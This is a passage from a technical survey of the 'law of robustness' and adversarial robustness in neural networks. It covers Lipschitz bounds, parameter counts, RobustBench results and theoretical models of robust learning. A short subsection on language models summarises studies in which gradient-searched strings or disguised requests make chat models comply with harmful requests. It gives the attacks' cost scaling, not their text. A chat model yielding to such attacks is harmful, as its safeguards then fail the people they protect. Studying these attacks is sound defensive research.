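A single real number can hold unlimited information, so one parameter could pick a function from a huge list of smooth functions. The number of parameters would then be meaningless. Bubeck and Sellke show that even a three-layer network can use one parameter this way. Their network has one adjustable parameter, which ranges up to $2^{2^d}$, and a special activation function that they can't write down explicitly. With up to $2^d/100$ random examples, it can fit at least three quarters of the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order $d^{3/2}$, whereas the law would require one of order $2^{d/2}$.

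No computer could store such a parameter, so the restriction matters more for the mathematics than for practice. If each of $p$ parameters is a 32-bit number, there are at most $2^{32p}$ networks, so $\log N$ is at most about $22p$ and the proof for finite families applies directly.

The two-layer conjecture allowed weights of any size, and Bubeck and Sellke left that case open. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves it up to a logarithm for activations made of straight pieces. For a ReLU network with $m$ units, his limit is

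$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge c\,\Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\log\big(C(m+1)nd/\Delta\big)}},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are fixed numbers. Each ReLU unit creates a crease along a flat surface, where the slope of the function jumps. Creases on different surfaces can't cancel each other, and in a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ no slope can jump by more than $2L$. Units that share a surface can be merged. However large the original weights are, a smooth function can thus be rewritten with bounded ones, and the grid argument works again.

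This proof doesn't cover smooth activations, which have no creases, because two nearly identical smooth units with enormous opposite weights can add up to a moderate function. Shmalo does have partial results for networks with very few smooth units. He calls two layers the critical depth because the law can fail with three. But the known three-layer counterexample relies on a special activation function, so whether the law holds for three-layer ReLU networks seems to be an open question.

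### Steep slopes and nearby errors

Having enough parameters to satisfy the law is necessary for a smooth fit but does not guarantee one. According to Peter's summary, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) found that random features models, which train only the last layer on top of random fixed units, stayed fragile by the paper's measure of sensitivity however many parameters they had. Tangent-kernel models, which approximate a network as linear in its parameters near their starting values, achieved the smoothness the law allows when they used even activation functions (those symmetric about zero) and $p$ was of order $nd$. The theorem of Vardi and colleagues shows that gradient training on nearly perpendicular data also leads to a fragile network, whatever its width.

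The Lipschitz constant is also a poor guide to where errors are, because it measures only the steepest slope anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. An example is a function with very narrow bumps around the training points. The bumps have steep sides, but a new input almost never lands near one.

Even if we ignore these gaps, the CIFAR-10 limit allows a robust network. The theorem scales inputs to a typical length of about 1. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, real images vary on a scale about 14 times as large, so a limit of 12 corresponds to a slope of about 0.9 in ordinary pixel units. With that slope and scores of 1 and −1, no change shorter than about 1.1 could flip a label, and that is more than twice the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. So the law doesn't explain why a network with a million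 parameters fails at that budget, even with the constants dropped and all 3,072 dimensions counted.

The law applies only to models that fit the noise. If training stops once the error reaches the noise level, the theorem gives no limit, and Bubeck and Sellke cite an earlier study of adversarial training in which stopping early did help. The same proof also shows that smooth models are bad at memorising noise. For a family of $N$ functions with Lipschitz constant $L$, and inputs from a single concentrated distribution, the gap between training and test loss is at most of order

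$$\max\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n},\; L\sqrt{\frac{c\log N}{nd}}\right),$$

apart from a term for the chance of failure. This version covers any bounded loss that changes smoothly with the output, not just the squared error.

### Other distributions and outputs

The factor of $d$ in the law comes entirely from the concentration of the inputs. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop that assumption and allow any distribution in a ball of radius 1. Their limit is

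$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \ge C\,\Delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}},$$

and it holds in any norm, including ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10 and a million parameters, $\sqrt{n/p}$ is only 0.22. They conclude that about $n$ parameters may be enough for a robust fit, and advise choosing a model about as large as the dataset or slightly larger. The advice doesn't follow. Their limit is low because it has to hold for every distribution, including one confined to a line, and on concentrated data a smooth fit still needs about $nd$ parameters.

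They also prove a lower limit on steepness, of order $\Delta\,n^{1/d}$, that doesn't depend on the model. If a space has few dimensions and many noisy examples, some examples with different labels must lie close together, and any function that fits them has to be steep. At $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3{,}072$, however, $n^{1/d}$ is about 1.004. It would be only 1.7 even if the images lay in a 20-dimensional subspace, so this crowding can't be what makes image classifiers fragile.

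Peter looks at distributions between these two cases. If the probability of a deviation falls as $e^{-t}$ rather than $e^{-t^2}$, the limit is still of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, but only while $Q$ is at most $61n$. He proves that some restriction of this kind is necessary. This restriction excludes the most interesting case, a model with $nd$ parameters, because $nd$ is far larger than $61n$ when $d$ is 3,072. Under a similar assumption, Bubeck and Sellke had expected a weaker limit of order $n\sqrt{d}/p$, which reaches 1 at $n\sqrt{d}$ parameters.

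His other extensions change less. For mixtures, the theorem can use the average of the components' constants $c$ instead of the worst one, if the labels depend only on the input. If each input depends on the one before it, as in a Markov chain, the limit stays the same but the theorem needs more examples. For a model with $K$ outputs, such as one score per class, the limit falls by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, or not at all if the noise is independent of the input. In an earlier theorem by Das, Batra and Srivastava (2025), which covers a broad family of loss functions, including common ones for classification, the limit falls by a factor of $K$.

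### A law for classifiers

A classifier's output jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant. The underlying score does have one, but multiplying the score by 100 multiplies the constant by 100 without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, called class stability.

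They consider a finite family of $N$ two-class classifiers, with $p = \log N \ge n$ as the measure of its size. Suppose a classifier's training error rate is at least Δ below the lowest true error rate in the family. Then, with high probability, the average distance to its boundary is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\sqrt{\frac{cp}{nd}}$$

or $\sqrt{c/d}$, whichever is larger. This needs a connected input space and a region for one of the two classes that includes its own boundary. Without these conditions, the limit is of order $p/(n\sqrt{d})$. With constants dropped, the first formula gives 0.08 for a million parameters and CIFAR-10's dimensions, the inverse of the earlier 12.

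This is much closer to what an attacker cares about, but concentration of measure makes it awkward to interpret. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so on a concentrated distribution it varies by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If its average size is much larger than that, nearly every input must be on the same side of the boundary and get the same label. The classifier could still fit the training labels by giving the other label to a small region around each exception. A classifier can be both stable and useful only if the inputs form a mixture with well-separated classes, a case that von Berg and colleagues say their method also handles.

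For families with continuous parameters, the theorem limits a different quantity, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. The average distance to the boundary is at least as large as this ratio, so an upper limit on the ratio doesn't limit the distance. The theorem for finite families is therefore stronger for real networks. It covers a network stored in 32-bit numbers if we replace $p$ by about $22p$.

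### Errors under attack on new inputs

All of these theorems take the training error as given, whereas robust accuracy concerns new inputs under attack. Bubeck and Sellke call the relation between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, try to connect them. Let $T$ be the mean squared error on the unaltered training data. They prove that under attacks of ℓ2 length up to ε, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on the training data by at least

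$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{T} + L\varepsilon\big)^2.$$

From this they derive a limit on $L$ of order $n^{1/d}$, the same as Wu and colleagues found without an attacker. For functions with small loss under attack, the limit also depends on ε.

The inequality is correct, but the gap it guarantees comes more from noise than from attacks. At ε = 0 it reduces to $\sigma^2 - T$, the gap that any model creates by fitting noise. As the attacker's budget ε grows, the guaranteed gap shrinks, and it disappears once $L\varepsilon$ reaches $\sigma - \sqrt{T}$.

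## Whether larger networks are more robust in practice

Larger networks are usually more robust when they are adversarially trained. Without adversarial training, extra parameters help very little, and even with it, better training data seems to have raised robust accuracy more than extra parameters have. These results are consistent with the law of robustness, which only rules out small networks fitting noisy data smoothly. But there is little evidence that today's networks are fragile because they have too few parameters.

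### The capacity experiment on MNIST

Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with real data from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who trained a series of convolutional networks on MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The smallest network had 2 filters in its first layer, 4 in its second and 64 hidden units, and all three numbers doubled from each network to the next. Nearly all the parameters connect the second layer to the hidden units, so each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count. The third network has about 200,000 parameters and the fifth about 3 million.

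After adversarial training with projected gradient descent, the smallest networks gave every digit the same label, which is right about 10% of the time, although ordinary training could make them accurate classifiers. Bubeck and Sellke estimate from the published graph that robust accuracy jumps to roughly 90% at about 200,000 parameters and rises to roughly 95% at 3 million. These figures depend on the attack. A network of the largest size kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 gradient steps, but only 89.3% against 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points.

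The collapse of the small networks is loosely consistent with the law. A network that gives every input the same score has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so a network too small to fit the data smoothly can still be smooth if it doesn't fit the data. But there might also be a robust network of that size that the training procedure didn't find.

### From 60,000 digits to ImageNet

For the 60,000 MNIST training digits, the law puts the number of parameters for a smooth fit at about 60,000 times the effective dimension of the data. Bubeck and Sellke take this dimension to be between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks in the experiment became robust between 200,000 and 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative" and concede several mismatches:

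- Nobody knows the right effective dimension. Published estimates for MNIST are slightly above 10, but the spread of the data matters too. A sphere of radius $r < 1$ behaves in the law as if its dimension were $d/r^2$.
- The law needs noisy labels, and MNIST has few unless the hard digits count as noise.
- The law concerns ℓ2 changes, while the experiment used ℓ∞ changes.
- The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, while the experiment measured accuracy under attack on new digits.

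The difference in norms matters on MNIST, where adversarially trained networks seem to threshold the pixels. A function that turns every value below 0.3 into 0 and every value above 0.7 into 1 needs a slope of at least 2.5 somewhere in between. Resisting ℓ∞ changes by thresholding therefore makes part of the network steeper, whereas the law is about how smooth a network can be.

Bubeck and Sellke consider the law much more accurate here than the old rule of thumb that fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ parameters. Which is more accurate depends on the part of the graph being predicted. The jump occurs at 200,000 parameters, which is about three times $n$ and 5 to 50 times below the law's range. The later gain occurs at 3 million parameters, which is 50 times $n$ and inside the law's range.

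For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke took 14 million images of about 200,000 values each and guessed that the effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values. Under the law, a robust network would then need an estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robust ImageNet networks had between 100 million and a billion at the time, so they raised the "tantalizing possibility" that good robust networks didn't exist yet simply because nobody had trained one large enough.

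Their range corresponds to an effective dimension of roughly 700 to 7,000. Yet one of the estimates they cite puts the dimension of ImageNet at about 40, which would require only 560 million parameters for the 14 million images they assume. The usual 1,000-class task has only about 1.3 million training images, which lowers the figure to about 50 million. Reasonable choices therefore give between 50 million and 100 billion parameters, and it is hard to see what experiment could contradict a range that wide.

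### Robust networks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

The most robust ImageNet network in *RobustBench*, a list by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues whose newest entries date from 2024, is 59.7% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 78.6% accurate on unaltered images. It is a Swin-L, a transformer that usually has about 200 million parameters, or a fiftieth of the low end of the ImageNet estimate. Whether this counts against the estimate depends on how robust a "good" network has to be, which Bubeck and Sellke don't specify. Even the networks that Hu and colleagues made robust with Lipschitz constraints in 2026 have only one to two billion parameters, so nobody seems to have tested the estimate with a large enough network.

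The effect of size is clearest in networks of one design from one paper. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) contributed four sizes of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design, to the list. The parameter counts here are the usual ones for each size.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 72.7% | 49.5% |
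| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 77.0% | 57.7% |

The largest network had seven times as many parameters as the smallest, and its robust accuracy was 8 points higher and its ordinary accuracy 4 points higher. Under attack, the smallest network still correctly labelled 68% of the images it had labelled correctly before, compared with 75% for the largest, so higher ordinary accuracy doesn't fully explain the larger networks' greater robustness. Bubeck and Sellke cite other studies in which size improved robustness more than ordinary accuracy. But size is far from the only factor. A WideResNet-50-2 from 2020 has more than twice as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T but a robust accuracy of only 38.1%.

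Several groups on the list trained two sizes of WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with the same method, so readers can compare the effect of size with that of training data. The smaller network has about 37 million parameters and the larger 267 million. The table shows their robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Additional training images | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs (2020) | 62.8% | 65.9% |
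| Generated images (2021) | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| Images from a better generator (2023) | 67.3% | 70.7% |

The larger network is about 3 points more robust in every row. The newest images and training methods raise the smaller network more than 6 points above its 2021 result in the second row, with no extra parameters. With enough generated images, a much smaller network can be more robust than a larger one. A ResNet-18, with about 11 million parameters, reached 58.5% robust accuracy after training on 100 million generated images. A WideResNet-34-20 from 2020, with over ten times as many parameters but no additional data, reached 53.4%.

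The best CIFAR-10 entry in the list has 73.7% robust accuracy, and Bunzel's 2026 comparison includes a network with 75.28%. The record rose from 44% to 71% between 2017 and 2023, and progress has slowed since then.

### Scaling size, data and compute separately

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) varied the width of adversarially trained networks and the number of training images to separate their effects. On MNIST, robust accuracy stopped improving beyond a moderate width, and the number of images mattered more. With few images, the networks were robust on the training digits but much less so on new ones. With more images, robust accuracy fell on the training set and rose on the test set until there were about 27,000 images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising with network size.

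We expect some of this from the law, which implies that a smooth fit gets harder with more examples and easier with more parameters. Robust accuracy on the training set is the closest these experiments come to measuring a smooth fit, and it changes in the expected direction, though they can't test the rate $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Robust accuracy on new images, which is what matters to users, can change in the opposite direction.

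Later studies fitted curves to many training runs and extrapolated them. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. This is compatible with the ConvNeXt figures, where robust accuracy rose faster than ordinary accuracy, because those figures compare two accuracies of adversarially trained networks rather than adversarial and ordinary training. Debenedetti and colleagues also had trouble reproducing some of the best published methods, which makes it riskier to infer a trend from a ranking.

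The most detailed curves come from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Seven settings of the image generators gave images of different quality. With few exceptions, a network saw each image only once. One of their formulas for the test loss, which combines performance with and without an attack, is

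$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + F,$$

where the other letters stand for numbers that they fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. No amount of scaling removes the floor $F$. Better images lower both $B$ and $F$.

Minimising this loss for a fixed amount of computation gives the best balance between network size $p$ and amount of data $n$. With good images, the best $p$ grows as the 0.48 power of the computation and the best $n$ as the 0.52 power, so both should grow at about the same rate. With the worst images, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for $p$ and 0.27 for $n$, because adding bad images helps little and the computation is better used to enlarge the network.

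The previous record holder for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was too large for the computation used to train it. It had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.7%. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.6%. So with a fixed amount of training computation, a larger network can be less robust. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that for networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1, the gains in certified accuracy from extra CIFAR-10-style images eventually diminish unless the network grows too.

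Bartoldson and colleagues used more computation to train the network that heads the RobustBench list. They don't give its parameter count, but extending their figures for shallower networks of the same width gives about 365 million. They trained it on 500 million samples, including about 300 million distinct generated images. If those images have 20 effective dimensions, then by the law with its constants dropped, fitting their noise smoothly would require about 6 billion parameters. The network has about a sixteenth of that and is still among the most robust ever trained. This is consistent with the law, because the network sees each generated image less than twice on average and has little chance to memorise the noise. It shows that a network can become more robust by not fitting the noise, instead of by having enough parameters to fit it smoothly.

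### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. If we enlarge their best network and its dataset by the same factor until they use that much computation, the network has about 10 trillion parameters. The law's figure for the original CIFAR-10 images was at most about 150 million, so the parameter count in the law doesn't explain why further progress takes so much computation.

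The estimate extends a trend from about $10^{21}$ operations to $10^{30}$, so one shouldn't rely on it too heavily. It also assumes that researchers keep using WideResNets and the same training method. Bartoldson and colleagues treat it as a reason to look for better methods rather than as a forecast.

The ceiling has some independent support. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their team to classify the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. On average, the three correctly classified about 64% of the altered images, about 25 percentage points fewer than of the originals. If people also correctly classified every altered image that the network did, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%.

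The three classifiers and GPT-4 were also used to judge whether each altered image still showed its original object. By that test, 727 images did not. Most of these were unclear, but in 39% the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. So when an attack targets a robust network, a change of 8/255 is enough to remove the object or turn it into a different one in about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. Benchmarks still count these images as failures. Without them, the best network's robust accuracy is 79.5% instead of 73.7%, and the estimate for people is 96.5%.

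Three researchers looking at tiny pictures are a small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. But the result shows that a perfect score on this benchmark isn't a sensible goal. There is also a 17-point gap between the network and people on valid images, which a badly chosen budget can't explain.

### Large networks without adversarial training

The standard CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy at 8/255 is a WideResNet-28-10, the smaller design in the CIFAR-10 table. RobustBench also lists its robust accuracy as 0% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which matters because the law is about ℓ2 changes.

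A rough calculation, which none of these papers makes, shows that this network should have had plenty of parameters. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the photographs in a class have an effective dimension of about 20, so 50,000 training images give $nd$ = 1 million. Ignoring constants, the law would then require 1 million parameters for a Lipschitz constant of about 1, and the network has 37 million. If all 3,072 dimensions counted, the law would require about 154 million, roughly four times as many as the network has, so the conclusion depends on the low effective dimension being the right one to use.

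The network's size wasn't the obstacle, whatever the dimension is. After adversarial training, the best network of the same design in the list has 67.7% robust accuracy. It has the same number of parameters, so the whole difference comes from training. This is consistent with the law, since having enough parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit.

Some experiments suggest that size helps without adversarial training, but most used weak attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger, ordinarily trained networks were more robust to one-step attacks, especially when the allowed changes were small. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), their results show zero accuracy at every size against projected gradient descent. Larger networks were also harder to fool with changes made for another network, because the two networks' gradients were less alike. This makes attacks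 harder when the attacker can't inspect the network, but it doesn't increase the distance from an input to the nearest error.

*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that wider networks held up better against the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, but the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimises the change more carefully, still fooled them. The paper concludes that capacity brings no real robustness. That is too strong as a general claim, because adversarially trained networks do become more robust with size, but the results are a reason for caution about gains that appear only under some attacks.

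Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, presents his results as support for the law. He used ordinary training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 26 small networks with roughly 10,000 to a million parameters. Accuracy rose with size and then levelled off. However, his main graphs average accuracy under attack with accuracy on unaltered images, so a network can score higher without being any more robust. When he corrected for this by dividing by accuracy on unaltered images, the trend weakened but didn't disappear. His strongest attack takes 20 steps of 2/255, which add up to about half of the usual MNIST budget of 0.3. Borji doubts that extra parameters will be enough and expects robust vision to need better designs.

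Von Berg and colleagues measure a quantity closer to the one in the theory, the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they report that this distance grows with the width of the network, as does test accuracy. This agrees with the direction of their law for classifiers. But the average distance can grow substantially and still be well below the perturbation budget. When a network has 0% robust accuracy, the distance must be below the budget for most images.

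### Language models

Studies of language models have also found that size improves robustness much more reliably when combined with adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compares models of different sizes, with and without such training, on tasks that include recognising spam. Without the training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more computation, whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation.

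Across the model sizes studied, attacks succeeded more often if attacker and defender both doubled their computation, so attackers had the advantage. That advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more computation than defending it, but this is an extrapolation, and the experiments did not show such a crossover.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to make a chat model comply with a harmful request. It compares versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using one attack that uses gradients to search for a string of text and another that disguises the request. Attacking the larger models took more computation, but they weren't correspondingly harder to break. The benefit of size also differed between the two attacks, and three sizes are too few to establish a trend.

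The law is difficult to apply to any of these results. A Lipschitz constant requires a distance between inputs, and text has no obvious one. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the right answer should change. Many attackers also face no limit on the size of their changes, because they may send the model any text they like. The proof also assumes that smooth functions are nearly constant over typical inputs. Bubeck and Sellke note that their proof doesn't depend on Euclidean distance, but that for some other distances it is hard to find realistic data with this property.

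Language models also probably do not fit the noise in their training text, which the law requires them to do. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that these models have enough capacity to bring the training loss close to zero, and that the law may help explain why they still generalise. But Bartoldson and colleagues give figures for a version of Llama with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at 32 bits per parameter, that is about a fifth of a bit per token, far too little to record the unpredictable part of the text.

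## Why training can miss a robust classifier that exists

People recognise photographs despite changes within the usual budgets, and the classes in standard image collections are separated by several times that size, so a robust classifier of these images very probably exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists three possible reasons we still don't have one: learning it may take too much data, it may take too much computation, or we may not have found the right training method. A popular version of the last possibility is that ordinary training rewards a network for using fragile signals in images because those signals do predict the label.

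### Too few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a model in which an input of class $y$, either 1 or −1, is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma z.$$

Here $z$ is standard normal noise and θ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, so its coordinates are about 1 in size. The noise level σ is of order $d^{1/4}$, much larger than any coordinate of θ.

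Suppose inputs have $d = 3{,}072$ coordinates and the noise level σ is 4.8. A learner who has seen one example can use it as the weight vector of a linear classifier, flipping its sign if the label is −1. On new inputs, the score in favour of the right class averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 1,300, so the classifier is about 99% accurate. But the absolute weights add up to about 12,000, because most of each weight is noise. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise level, can therefore lower the score by about 3,000, which reduces accuracy to about 50%.

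Averaging several examples reduces the noise in the weights. By the same arithmetic, five examples give 99% robust accuracy at a budget of ε = 0.25, and 13 give it at ε = 0.5. If the standard deviation of a pixel value is 0.25, the usual CIFAR-10 budget is about an eighth of it. The equivalent budget in this model is about 0.6, which takes 20 examples to withstand. With unlimited data, the classifier has 99% robust accuracy at budgets up to about 1.

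Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging works with on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ examples, and that no learning method works with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$. At $d = 3{,}072$, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55 and $\sqrt{d}/\log d$ is about 7, so the result of the direct calculation above falls in or near that range, ignoring constants.

The lower limit comes from what the learner can know about θ. If θ is random, the best estimate of it from $n$ examples has coordinates of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$. An attacker who subtracts this estimate from inputs of one class and adds it to inputs of the other makes the two classes look the same to anyone who has seen only those examples. One change per class therefore defeats every learning method, which is an extreme form of transfer between models. The attack needs a budget as large as the estimate's largest coordinate,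 which is about 0.75 for one example when $d = 3{,}072$. At this dimension, the proof gives no useful limit for a budget of 0.25, so the theorem mainly shows how the number of examples needed grows with the dimension.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs only one example for any budget below 1, because rounding undoes the attack. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and a fixed rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training digits networks needed for robustness. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

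### What more data has achieved

In 2018, results on CIFAR-10 suggested that adversarial training lacked enough data. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network that classified every training image correctly, even under attack. On new images, it was 87% accurate when they were unaltered but only 47% accurate under attack. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered images stopped improving with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

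The extra images don't all need labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability means that the prediction stays the same under small changes to the input, so measuring it doesn't require labels. Using unlabelled images to train for stability improved robust accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

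Since then, researchers have used generated images to train on far more data than the Gaussian model would require. If 50,000 photographs are enough for ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, the model's factor of $\sqrt{d}$, about 55, puts the requirement for robust accuracy at about 2.8 million. Bartoldson and colleagues used about 300 million distinct generated images, over 100 times that number, and reached 73.7% robust accuracy. A shortage of data was therefore part of the problem, but the network is still well short of human performance. The comparison is rough, because generated images are no substitute for the same number of new photographs, and the network was also larger.

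*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that additional training data can lower an adversarially trained model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Too much computation

Bubeck and colleagues doubt that data is the main obstacle. Suppose one of $N$ candidate classifiers is known to be robust. We can test every candidate on the training data under attack and keep the best, and about $\log N$ examples are enough for the winner to be nearly as robust on new inputs. Because the requirement grows only logarithmically, the list can be enormous. The Gaussian model has roughly $2^d$ essentially different versions of θ, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough. If a neural network with $m$ weights and $\ell$ layers could generate the images, the number would be of order $m\ell$, up to a logarithmic factor. For a large generator that is many millions of images, and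 testing every candidate would take far too long.

They then construct a task in which a robust classifier exists and about $d$ examples determine it, but no efficient algorithm in the very broad statistical-query class can find it. A statistical-query algorithm has no access to individual examples. It chooses a function of the input and label with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole distribution, with an error of at most τ. Answering $T$ such queries from real data takes about $T/\tau^2$ examples. Gradient training fits this description because each step uses an average over examples. Logistic regression and support vector machines also fit it, but nearest-neighbour methods don't.

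The two classes differ only in a few hidden directions out of $d$. In every other direction, both have the same Gaussian distribution. In the hidden directions, they take different values, but their mean, variance and further moments match up to some order. For example, one class could take the values 1 and −1 equally often, while the other takes 0 two thirds of the time and $\sqrt3$ and $-\sqrt3$ one sixth of the time each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like a standard normal variable, yet values from different classes are always more than 0.7 apart. The actual construction matches many more moments and blurs the values slightly.

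Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly. An algorithm that isn't given them has to search for them, and almost every query returns the same answer as it would for pure Gaussian noise. There are exponentially many possible sets of hidden directions, nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query can rule out only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck and colleagues prove that an algorithm needs exponentially many queries even if the answers are exponentially precise.

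Finally, they add one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is easy to learn and perfectly accurate on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can erase the difference in that coordinate with a change of length ρ. Learning a classifier that resists changes larger than ρ is therefore as hard as before.

In this first construction, the robust classifier withstands changes of constant length, or up to nearly $\sqrt{\log d}$ with a somewhat weaker hardness result. For $d = 3{,}072$, the larger limit is about 3, ignoring constants, while inputs have a length of about 55. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), gives a task whose robust classifier withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs themselves. It also replaces the restriction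 to statistical queries with a standard cryptographic assumption.

These results prove that computational limits can keep training from finding a robust classifier, but not that they do so for photographs. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important open question for their thesis is whether the problem is also hard for natural distributions. In the artificial task, an efficient statistical-query algorithm can hardly beat guessing once it has to be robust. On CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training by gradient descent gets nearly three quarters right under attack, while guessing among the ten classes would get about a tenth right. Classifying the rest robustly may be computationally hard, but nobody has shown this.

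### Accuracy from fragile signals

The small extra coordinate in that task helps classification only when there is no attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a data model with many such coordinates. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate equals $y$ with probability $q$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak coordinates is normally distributed with mean $ay$ and variance 1, where $a = 3/\sqrt{d}$.

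For $d = 3{,}072$, $a$ is 0.054, so a single weak coordinate predicts $y$ barely better than chance. But the average of the weak coordinates has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$ and a mean three times that size, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of $2a$, or 0.11, can shift every weak coordinate's mean from $ay$ to $-ay$. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong coordinate, which is 1 or −1, hardly changes.

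Every accurate classifier has this problem. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is μ, its robust accuracy at this budget is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\mu.$$

With $q$ = 95%, a classifier with 99% accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has 95% standard and robust accuracy. The bound is low at high accuracy because an attacked input usually has a strong coordinate that points to its own class and weak ones that point to the other. It looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong coordinate is wrong. Those unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must get most of them right, which requires following the weak coordinates.

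Unlike in the Gaussian model, this limit holds even with unlimited data. Adversarial training is also necessary here. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method classifies over 99% of unaltered inputs correctly but under 1% of adversarial ones, whereas the adversarially trained version reaches 95% on both.

One objection is that the attack changes the correct answer. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the altered inputs aren't proper adversarial examples under its stricter definition. When the strong coordinate points to one class and all the weak ones have moved to a second class, the odds are typically over a million to one that an input like that came from the second class, so a classifier that changes its answer is making the best possible guess. The model describes images only if people judge by something like the strong coordinate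 and we count their judgement as the truth.

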